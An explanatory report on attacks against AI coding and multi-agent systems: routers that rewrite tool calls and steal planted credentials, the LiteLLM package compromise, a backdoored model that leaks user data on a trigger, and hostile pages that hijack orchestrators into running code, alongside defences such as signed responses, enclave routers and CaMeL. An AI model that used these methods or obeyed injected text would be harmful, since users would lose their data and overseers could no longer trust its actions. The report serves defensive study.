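The main example is a tool described as writing text to a file. Its code also sends the length of the text to an outside server that collects usage statistics. The analysis finds both effects and lists them in a summary, which the agent program receives when it connects. If the user's policy forbids network traffic while the agent works on confidential code, the program blocks the call.

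The summary alone isn't precise enough to judge file access, because the analysis can't determine which location the agent will choose. Writing to the project folder is fine, but writing to the user's startup settings usually isn't. The tool's developer therefore wraps each file action in a small sandbox that checks the actual location against rules sent with the call. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every such action and that nothing in the code can alter the rules.

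Adam and colleagues tested a prototype in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. It allowed every harmless version and blocked every harmful one. Anthropic's sandbox, which applied one fixed policy to the whole tool server, blocked a legitimate change to a settings file and let two leaks through. Adam and colleagues chose the scenarios to illustrate their design, so the results show that it can work but don't measure how often it would.

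The design depends heavily on other people. Tool developers have to add the small sandboxes, and somebody has to supply a correct policy for each request. The prototype assumes that such a policy is available. For remote tools, the server's hardware would also have to prove that the server is running the code that the researchers' program analyzed. That would address one of the main worries about remote tools, but few servers are likely to offer such proof soon.

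The analysis also stops where a tool hands work to a shell command, a database or a web service. The system can limit which domains a tool contacts, but it cannot control whether the tool reads or publishes posts there. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, and the researchers expect Python and JavaScript to be considerably harder. Most tools use those languages. Of the servers that Zha and colleagues collected, 57% contained TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and 44% contained Python.

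Holzbauer and colleagues found that 56% of the skills on ClawHub contain only instructions for the agent, with no script to analyze. The harm such a skill can do depends on the agent's other tools, so developers have to limit what those tools can do.

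## Tampering between the agent and the model: the study of 428 LLM routers

Even if a developer vets every tool and gives each agent only the few it needs, the agent still takes its instructions from a model, usually through an outside call to someone else's computers. Each call carries the agent's growing prompt, which may include source code, customer files and any password a tool has printed. A malicious remote tool receives only the arguments the agent sends it, but whoever handles the model calls can read everything the agent has read and choose the commands it will run.

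Many developers put another company in this position by changing one setting, replacing the model's address with that of an LLM router. The router gives them access to many models with one key and can switch providers when one fails. Some routers also charge less than the providers or serve regions where direct access is restricted. The agent can't work without the router, so the router's address has to go on the egress allowlist.

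### Where the encryption ends

Agents connect to models over TLS, the encryption that secure websites use. TLS protects a connection between two endpoints, and when a developer sets up an agent to use a router, the router becomes one of those endpoints. A model call through the router then takes four steps.

1. The agent program encrypts the request and sends it to the router.
2. The router decrypts it and now holds the prompt, files and tool definitions as readable text.
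3. The router opens a second encrypted connection and forwards the request to the provider.
4. The router decrypts the provider's response, encrypts it again for the first connection and sends it to the agent.

Although both connections are secure, the router can change the response in step 4 without breaking any encryption. The agent program can confirm that the response came from the router and has the right format, but an altered tool call passes both checks. The program has no original to compare it with and no signature from the provider to verify.

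Routers also buy access from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who pays a reseller. The reseller gets keys from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, a large commercial router, to reach the company running the model. The developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the routers behind it. If any of them alters a response, the others pass it on without detecting the change.

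### What the 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 routers. They bought access to 28 on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account with each router, connected a sandboxed coding agent and gave it realistic programming tasks. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also sent planted credentials through the routers to see whether anyone used them.

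| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

A router counted as injecting code only if it replaced part of a tool call with an attacker-controlled command or software package. It counted as using a cloud credential only if the credential later showed activity at Amazon. A router that stored credentials for later use would have been missed, so 17 is a minimum. The wallet held less than $50.

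One of the two routers with triggers did nothing malicious during the first 50 requests. The other altered responses only when the agent was running commands without asking the user and the project was written in Rust or Go. As with Deadbugz, a short trial would have found nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that other routers may have had triggers that their tests never set off.

Nine routers in 428 is 2.1%, but this shouldn't be taken as an estimate for routers in general. The sample comes from the low-priced end of the market, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers are built from two open-source templates. It excludes the private gateways that large companies run. The sample of paid routers is also too small to compare with the free ones, because finding one malicious router among 28 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about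 0.1% to 18%.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a different part of the market, confirmed no malicious code in 3,332 responses from 20 routers, most of them chosen for having English websites and accepting cards or PayPal. This is compatible with the result of the 428-router study, because even if 2.1% of such routers were malicious, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent harmless, self-contained requests, so they would have missed a router that reacts only to long agent sessions or to credentials.

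Four routers also returned tool calls after the request had forbidden them, although none did so in a second round of tests 11 to 18 days later. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. These routers may have added hidden text to the prompt or miscounted the tokens, and a customer can't tell which.

An honest operator may also pass traffic to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use, and strangers used it to process 100 million tokens. The researchers then set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Other services began sending their customers' traffic through these decoys. The traffic came to about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running tool calls without asking for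 approval. A malicious operator in the researchers' place could have run commands on those users' machines with the simplest kind of alteration.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Companies can avoid strangers' routers by running their own, often with the open-source program LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a server unconnected with the project. A router is a valuable target because it holds keys for every model provider a company uses.

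Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the attackers probably got in. LiteLLM's code was checked before release with a security scanner called Trivy. They had not pinned Trivy to one version, so a compromised copy ran in the same environment as the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code never changed, so a customer who reviewed it would not have found the attackers' changes.

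LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. The number of victims is unknown, since one company's automated builds can download a package many times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because it used pinned versions.

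PyPI recommends pinning packages by fingerprint and waiting a few days before installing new releases. Three days would have been more than enough here. But waiting also delays urgent fixes, which LiteLLM has needed. In August it fixed a flaw that, according to Crosley, let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose. PyPI therefore advises combining the wait with a scanner that lets security updates through early.

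The malicious versions stole secrets. They are not known to have altered any model responses, but an attacker whose code runs inside a router can do that too.

### SIDEL: what agents do with an altered response

Liu and colleagues showed that some routers alter responses. In July 2026, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, measured what happens next. They write a response *r* as two parts:

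*r* = ⟨*r*<sub>txt</sub>, *r*<sub>act</sub>⟩

A model's response can contain both text for the developer to read, such as "I'll run the tests now," and a tool call that the agent program executes. The two don't have to match. A router can change the tool call and leave the text alone, so the developer reads a sensible explanation of something the agent did not do. The router can also rewrite the text to fit the new tool call, so that even a careful reader finds no mismatch.

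Fu and colleagues built a test system called SIDEL around a router they controlled. It records an agent working normally on a programming task, then replays the same model responses with one altered, so that any difference in what the agent does comes from the alteration. The team wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and installing harmful packages. They inserted each call into three tasks, at four levels of subtlety. At the crudest level, the router replaced the whole response. At the most subtle, it had the same model write a new response around the malicious call, with no visible sign that the call had been inserted.

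Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the open-source agent OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls at any level. This is not very surprising, because the agents were set to run tool calls without approval, and none of them checks where a call came from. The tests of stricter settings are more informative. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it relies on an instruction to the model, and the router had replaced the model's answer. Some agents can have a model review risky actions, but those review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too. Again, the agents stopped none of the malicious calls.

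The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so it doesn't show that users would miss every attack. But when it tested Claude Code running on four different models, inserting a malicious call lowered the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so a developer who judges an agent by whether the bug is fixed would rarely suspect an attack.

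Code changes can be especially hard to spot. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a router change one line of a correct fix that Claude Code was about to make to Django, a framework for building websites. The new line stopped Django from neutralizing untrusted text, which would let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. All the project's tests passed, and the agent reported that the fix was verified. In 60 trials on Django with five models, altered responses led to code that failed a hidden security check 69% of the time, compared with 10.5% for unaltered ones.

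### Checking tool calls before they run

Agent programs can inspect tool calls before executing them. In SIDEL, Fu and colleagues tried an allowlist of network addresses and software packages. It stopped between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how subtle the alteration was, and 30% to 44% of what it blocked was harmless. They also tried four models as reviewers, contacting them directly so that the router couldn't interfere. The reviewers stopped between 39% and 64% of the malicious calls, but never examined calls that edited existing files, the kind of change that Luo and colleagues made to Django.

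Liu and colleagues tested a policy gate that refuses shell commands that download from unlisted addresses or install unlisted packages. According to Crosley, it blocked all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly refused 1% of harmless commands. This is far better than the result in SIDEL, but the choice of samples explains much of the gap. All the malicious samples in Liu and colleagues' test were of the kind the gate looks for. A quarter of those in SIDEL introduced bugs, which often involve no outside address or package. The gate stopped no attacks in a second test, where Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew about it and put the hostile code at an approved address or in a local script.

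A gate is still worth having because it adds little overhead and stops the simplest alterations. It has to refuse a command whenever the check itself fails. A developer can build the gate as a hook in Claude Code, but Crosley points out that a hook that crashes or times out does not block the call. If the session approves calls automatically, the command then runs.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell patterns. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it flagged 89% of plain alterations but only about half of the alterations that swapped one package for another or waited for a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, which would mean about 20 false alarms for an agent that makes 300 calls for one request. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% cut detection of plain alterations to 43.5% and made the screening almost useless against swapped packages.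 These figures, like those for the gate, come from artificial samples.

Better detectors probably won't solve this. A one-line change to a program can be valid, tidy and plausible, with nothing wrong except that the model didn't write it. Luo and colleagues ran several detectors directly on altered code, and the best one caught 30% of it in one set of programming tasks and 9% in Django.

The third measure Liu and colleagues tested is a transparency log, a record that the agent program can add to but not change. Each entry is about 1.26 KB and holds the request, the response, the router's address and a fingerprint of the response. The log doesn't stop attacks, but if a router later turns out to be malicious, the log shows which sessions went through it and which credentials need replacing. The log alone can't show that the router altered a response, because it contains the response the agent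 received, and the original may exist only at the provider. It also collects any secrets in the prompts, so Crosley advises removing them before saving anything.

### Connecting directly

Connecting directly to the provider removes the risk from the router, and is usually the better choice for a developer who uses only one or two models. The provider still reads every prompt, as it would with a router.

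Some developers can't give up the router, for example because their company needs central billing, automatic switching between providers or access from a restricted region. They can at least choose an operator they could hold to a contract, and avoid letting agents run commands without approval when using any other operator's router. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox also helps, because they are then unlikely to end up in a prompt sent through the router.

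### Responses signed by the provider

Liu and colleagues think the real remedy is for providers to sign their responses. Email has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sender's mail service signs a message so that the recipient can detect changes made on the way.

Signing the entire response would cause trouble, because honest routers rearrange fields and spacing as they pass messages on, and every such change would invalidate the signature. Luo and colleagues therefore sign only what determines the agent's actions. In their system, sign-c, a gateway beside the model signs

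*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

where *s* and *t* identify the session and the turn, *q* is the agent's request, and *c* contains the tool calls and the reason the model stopped. The function κ puts these into a standard form that ignores harmless rearrangement, and *H* computes a fingerprint. A small program beside the agent recomputes *b* from what it sent and received, and lets the agent act only if the signature matches. Including the session and turn prevents a router from reusing an old signed response. Including the request reveals whether the router changed the question.

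A router might remove the signature and pass on the response as if the provider had never signed it. To prevent this, the program beside the agent has to know in advance that the provider signs its responses and which public key it uses. Both facts can be built into the program or come directly from the provider, but they can't come through the router.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 honest ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that typically took almost 18 seconds. But Luo and colleagues tested it on only one router program and did not cover every way routers reassemble streamed responses or convert between providers' formats. The signature also doesn't cover ordinary text, so an agent that runs code it finds there would need a broader version. Signing alone doesn't stop a router from reading secrets in the request. Sign-c has an optional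 encryption layer for that, which also needs the provider's cooperation.

Providers have taken only a first step against this tampering. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical controls that regulators could require, reports that Anthropic and Google attach signatures that the two companies can check themselves, while OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service do not sign individual tool calls. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the agent has to return the signature with its next request, and Google refuses the request if a required signature is missing. This protects the provider's record of the conversation but does little for the agent, which cannot check the signature before running the tool call and has already run it by the time Google does.

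### AEGIS: a router that can prove what it runs

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose a router called AEGIS that needs no help from providers. It handles readable text only inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The rest of the router, including accounts and billing, stays outside and receives only encrypted data and usage figures.

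An enclave is useful only if the customer knows which program is running in it. The hardware can prove this through a process called attestation.

1. The operator publishes the source code of the program. The customer, or a coding agent working for the customer, reads it, builds the program and computes its fingerprint, called a measurement.
2. The operator loads the program into the enclave, and the hardware computes the measurement of what is actually there.
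3. A small program beside the customer's agent sends the enclave a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed statement containing the measurement, the random number and a fingerprint of the enclave's encryption certificate.
4. The customer's program checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the measurement matches the one from step 1, and that the random number and certificate belong to this connection.
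5. Only then does it send the prompt.

The order matters because a secret can't be taken back once the customer has sent it. A program that only forwards text can also be short enough to read, and the trusted part of AEGIS is 851 lines long. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in it. Claude Code found all ten, Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Ten planted flaws are too few to show that an agent would catch a carefully hidden one.

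AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues describe: altered commands, swapped packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and theft of secrets. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, only 2 of them from the enclave, and about 183 milliseconds to a 4 MB request.

The overhead is modest, but an operator has to choose to offer such a router, and someone who sells access through stolen keys won't. AEGIS also forwards requests unchanged, so it can't translate between providers' formats as many routers do. The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, which sometimes let an attacker reconstruct parts of a streamed answer. The customer also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Xie and colleagues did not consider physical attacks on the enclave.

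*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes another design, which puts more of the router's work inside the enclave, including the choice of provider and the rules for switching when one fails. A signed record at the end shows the customer which route the request took and ties that route to the complete response. This design keeps more of the router's useful features but requires trusting more code.

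### When the response is genuine but harmful

Signatures and attestation establish that a response arrived as the provider sent it, but not that the response is correct. A model can misunderstand a request or follow a prompt injection on a web page, and the provider will still sign the resulting tool call. Luo et al. and Xie et al. both assume an honest provider.

The model itself may be compromised. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. An attacker could publish such a model as a specialist assistant for, say, medical questions. The model answers normally until a question contains a certain combination of ordinary words from its field. It then calls a tool to read what the agent has stored about the user and sends the information to the attacker's server, disguised as a search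 request.

People would download this model and run it on their own machines, so there might be no router and no outside model call to protect. Each tool call would be exactly what the model produced. An egress allowlist that excluded the attacker's server would stop the data from leaving, provided it also applied to the search tool. Zhang and Pei assumed the agent could contact any address, which they say is common among people who host their own models.

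## One agent misleading another: attacks on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

In a multi-agent application, agents act on one another's reports as well as on a model's responses. An agent can pass on hostile content it has read, even if the model is trustworthy and every response arrives unaltered.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on applications that ran on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three frameworks for running several agents together. Hostile content, such as a web page an agent read during a harmless task, got the application to run the attacker's code.

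### Data and metadata

The reports that agents exchange contain data and metadata. Data is what an agent found, such as the prices on a supplier's page. Metadata describes the work itself, such as whether a step succeeded, whether a page opened, or whether another agent has to do something first. An orchestrator passes the data on and uses the metadata to decide which agent acts next.

Both usually arrive as ordinary text in one message. If a hostile page contains text that resembles an error report, the web agent may repeat it, and the orchestrator can't distinguish it from a real error. The attacker only needs the web agent to describe the page accurately, not to do anything harmful.

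The orchestrator also trusts the text more because it comes from another agent. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* describes the agents as confused deputies that launder malicious data from one another.

### A normal run and a hijacked run

The application can be drawn as a directed graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can send work or results to the second. Take an orchestrator *O*, a web agent *W* and an agent *C* that runs code. A user asks for a summary of a web page, and a normal run follows this path:

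user → *O* → *W* → *O* → user

The orchestrator gives the address to the web agent, receives a summary, judges the task complete and answers. The code agent never acts. A hostile page can change this sequence.

1. The user makes the same request, and the orchestrator gives the address to the web agent.
2. The web agent opens the page, where the attacker's text presents running some code as a necessary step in the task.
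3. The web agent includes this in its report.
4. The orchestrator reads it as the status of the task and assigns the step to the code agent.
5. The code agent receives an ordinary instruction from its orchestrator and runs the code.

The path is now user → *O* → *W* → *O* → *C*. The developer set up every connection in it, so a filter that blocked unknown connections between agents would not stop the attack. The attacker only changed which connection the orchestrator chose. Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit with a shorter path, because there the web agent could hand work directly to the code agent.

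Applications choose the next agent in different ways, and AutoGen supports three common ones. A planning orchestrator keeps a list of steps and assigns each one. A selector uses a model to read a shared conversation and pick the next speaker. In a round-robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order. False metadata can change the orchestrator's plan or the selector's choice of speaker. It can't change the round-robin order, but the hostile text is still in the conversation when the code agent's turn comes. According to Trail of Bits, the attacks worked across different arrangements.

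### How often the attacks worked

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, malicious web pages led to code execution in 45 to 64% of runs, averaged over the models. The abstract of a later version gives 58 to 90% for GPT-4o alone, depending on the orchestrator. The second range is higher because it leaves out models that were harder to hijack, so it doesn't show that the attack improved.

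Triedman and colleagues also tried ordinary injection attacks on the same systems, and these almost never worked. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train models to distrust commands in a web page, but an orchestrator is supposed to respond when another agent reports a problem.

The attacks succeeded even when individual agents refused to perform harmful actions. An orchestrator is supposed to work around failed steps, so it may treat a refusal as a failure and give the step to another agent, which sees a short instruction but not the page it came from.

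Without a container, the attacker's code could run on the user's own device. A container kept the code away from the rest of the machine, but the attacker could still steal any sensitive data inside the container. An egress allowlist would limit where the code could send that data, though it would still have the weakness that the Cowork leak exposed.

### Tests on current models

These are 2025 results on models that developers have since replaced. No 2026 study appears to have repeated the experiment on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with current models. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match and tested six coding agents. Text that a main agent forwarded to a sub-agent gained the authority of a user's message. When the agents could act without restriction, attacks through this route achieved all 13 of their goals, including code execution, on every product.

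In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results for plain injections. They took a standard prompt injection test, split its tools among several agents under an orchestrator, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each model. With no added defense, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The attacks came from a fixed public set, though, and an attacker who adapts to the system would probably do better.

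In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) measured wrong answers rather than code execution. They gave Claude Code and Codex a store of fictional documents and a question with two possible answers. At least one document was a forgery supporting the wrong answer. Each forgery had two clues that a careful reader could notice: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the reference line that every genuine record had.

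In some runs the strong main model searched the documents itself. In others it had to rely on a sub-agent, either a cheaper model or one of equal strength. Claude Code used Opus 5 with Haiku 4.5 as the cheaper model, and Codex used two versions of GPT-5.6. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model with cheaper sub-agent | Strong model with equal sub-agent |
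|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did harm when the main model accepted a report from a weaker sub-agent, but not when the sub-agent was equally capable. Opus 5 pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 runs when it read the five forged documents itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. Opus then gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 runs, and in 54 of the 84 runs where Haiku's report left it out. This link between omissions and wrong answers is only a correlation, and it did not hold for the false expert note.

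The title is slightly overstated. In the second row, the system did much better than its weakest agent, which shows that Opus caught some of Haiku's mistakes. Strong models also failed by themselves on other forgeries. Codex's main model accepted a simple false correction notice in 172 of 180 runs. Wang and Mannby also made the main agents delegate, while in ordinary use an agent might sometimes check the documents itself.

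Explicit instructions to the reading agent failed wherever they were tried. The forgeries that worked just looked like records. The label on a message can also matter as much as its content. In a separate comparison, models accepted a false report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in 18 of 39 when the same words arrived as a message from a peer.

### Fixed paths between agents

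The most direct response is to have ordinary code, not the model, choose the next agent, or at least refuse some steps. Trail of Bits suggests attaching a record of sources to each input, adding to it at every handover, and blocking forbidden sequences before anything runs. The check has to be independent of the language model because an attacker can manipulate an agent into misreporting its own security.

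A rule for the office assistant could forbid the coder from acting on anything from the web reader. This would stop the hijacked run, but also the employee's task, since the coder needs the supplier's prices. A looser rule that lets the prices through may also let hostile text through.

Fixed paths also make an application less able to handle surprises. If the supplier's prices turn out to be in a spreadsheet, the coder can open it only if someone planned for that. Trail of Bits also advises against loops, after building a demonstration of the risk. The code agent published a page, the web agent read it, and the page changed how the web agent behaved from then on. But agents use loops to correct each other's work, so removing them all would make a coding application much less effective.

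A fixed turn order is also only as safe as the agents in it. A round-robin, for example, gives the code agent a turn in every cycle.

### Structured messages in place of free text

The web reader could return a product code, a price and a date, and the program could reject anything else, such as an instruction in the price field. Trail of Bits gives the similar example of a weather application whose memory should accept only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as the user's preferred unit.

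Anthropic points out that a sub-agent can either filter hostile text or make it seem more trustworthy than it is, and this is the favorable case, filtering. Which happens depends mostly on what the sub-agent can send and what the receiver does with it.

Structured messages leave out information that the developer didn't expect to need, such as a note on the supplier's page that prices will rise next month. Adding a comments field would preserve the note, but it could also let an attacker's instructions through again. Structured messages can also carry false content. The wrong answers in Wang and Mannby's test were names, which would pass any format check.

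Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested format checks combined with a limit on message length and a classifier that looks for instructions. In a six-agent application for analyzing financial documents, the combination cut the success rate of injections through tool results from 43% to 9.5% and added 12 milliseconds per message. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. A typical request involved 15 messages, so if the errors were independent, about 30% of requests would trigger at least one false alarm.

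These figures are weaker evidence than the others because the models were old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3) and the attacks did not adapt to the defenses. The paper also reports that 4.2% of attacks still succeeded with all its defenses combined, although the rates it gives for each type of attack average about 3.2%.

### Checking the original source

An orchestrator can also ask for evidence. Wang and Mannby tested three defences in an agent product where the forgery had produced 15 wrong answers in 40 runs. Wrong answers fell to 3 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, to 1 when the instructions only warned that the documents might be unreliable, and to 0 when the main agent had to read the record itself. Forty runs of each defence are too few to establish which is best.

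An orchestrator that reads the record loses part of the saving from using a cheaper sub-agent and is exposed to the raw text that the sub-agent was supposed to keep away from it. This may be worthwhile for a strong model facing forged records, since the strong models resisted explicit instructions. It is less worthwhile when the orchestrator can call a code agent and the attacker has time to refine the text. It is safer to have a strong model with no other tools read the record, though this costs more.

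Warnings are very easy to add, but they can make agents less useful to one another. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné et al., 2025) tested defenses that included general safety instructions. These defenses reduced the spread of malicious instructions but also tended to reduce collaboration.

### Trust labels that survive forwarding

Protecting each agent separately does not necessarily protect the application. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, a design that separates an agent's plan from untrusted data. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to also email the data to an outsider.

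The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as untrusted data, and their plans did not change. The orchestrator then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent without the "untrusted" label. That agent treats requests from the orchestrator as instructions from its user, so it followed the planted text and sent the email.

Their remedy splits each call between agents into two parts:

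call = (*m*, *v*)

Here *m* is the instruction that the receiving agent's planning model reads, and *v* is a set of named values that the model can use but cannot read. The orchestrator writes "send the provided content to the recipient" in *m* and puts the summary in *v*. A program tracks where every value came from and blocks the call if *m* depends on anything a tool returned. Values in *v* keep their labels when they move to the next agent, which can still identify them as untrusted.

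When each agent used CaMeL but the agents exchanged ordinary messages, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, and every successful attack exploited a handover between agents. With the two-part calls, none succeeded. The gain is small because so few attacks succeeded without them, but a targeted attacker would focus on the handover.

In a test of industrial work, the two-part calls lowered the task completion rate by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Protecting each agent had already lowered it by an average of 21.6 points. The method also assumes that every agent has one parent, so agents that write to a shared memory or talk as equals would need something more general. The tracking program can also miss cases where untrusted data affects a value indirectly.

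Signed messages are easier to add but serve a different purpose. Paul and Nandy had each agent sign its messages and attach a record of who had contributed, which took 3 milliseconds per message. They report that attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. A signature stops an outsider from forging a message, but an agent that reads web pages and has been misled will still sign its misleading report. Much of the reduction must therefore come from the record of contributors, which helps only if the receiving agent acts on it.

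### Separate permissions

A developer can also limit what a misled agent can do. In Paul and Nandy's application, rules outside the models allowed each agent only the tools for its role, and no agent managed to use a tool outside that role. But the success rate of attacks through messages stayed at 31%, because an agent can do harm with its own tools.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on an application with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that sent email. The database agent could read a private table of Social Security numbers only when the user was allowed to see it, so an attacker could not get the numbers by using the application directly. Instead, the attacker planted text in a public table and waited for a privileged user to ask a harmless question that led the database agent to read that table.

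The database agent then fetched the private numbers, which this user was allowed to see. In its report, it told the orchestrator to send them on, and the notification agent mailed them to the attacker. No agent exceeded its permissions. Of the five models tested, all from 2025, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every version of the attack.

Dividing the tools among agents failed here because the orchestrator could still use them together. Permissions have to limit what the agents can do in combination. For example, the notification agent could be allowed to write only to company addresses, or it could lose access to email once any agent in the session has read outside text. Trail of Bits recommends the second approach. It would have stopped this leak if the application had treated the public table as outside text, but it would also stop the office assistant from emailing Dana a price comparison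 based on a supplier's web page. A fixed list of recipients is the better limit for that task.

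## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions: the CaMeL design

A fixed list of recipients limits the damage after hostile text has misled an agent. Model providers also try to keep the text from misleading the agent, by training models to ignore injected instructions and filtering what agents read. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, instead assumes that any model that reads untrusted text may obey it, and therefore gives that model no part in choosing which tools the agent uses.

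### How well trained models resist

Claude Opus 4.7's rate of about 0.1% on single attempts comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Anthropic gives newer results in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the model's safety tests. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they worked on many models, and ran them in 37 scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once.

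| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

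A rate of 0.1% is low, but attackers can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%.

Real attempts are probably not independent. If an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes read by the same model, the email may work in almost all of them or almost none. The expected number of successes is still one, but they come in clusters. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

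Some tasks are also much easier to attack than others. VentureBeat reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 98% by the twentieth. Attacks probably succeeded quickly on some tasks and almost never on others.

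Testing against a fixed set of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Gray Swan therefore trained an automated attacker, which made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker's newest version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

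Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers rarely get that chance. All the successful attacks came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Users are still exposed to such attacks, because Opus 4.8 answers when a filter for cybersecurity content blocks Fable 5.1. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. That is encouraging, but the two groups aren't directly comparable, because the filter may have sent the more dangerous requests to the older model.

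Layers of filtering help. Claude Code's auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. When Anthropic tested the same combination in Cowork, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios, while 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. But the attacks had been effective against an older model, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) objects to relying on detection rates at all. He writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that detection misses.

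### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a tag on a piece of data that records where it came from and who may read it. A CaMeL agent handles a request in five steps.

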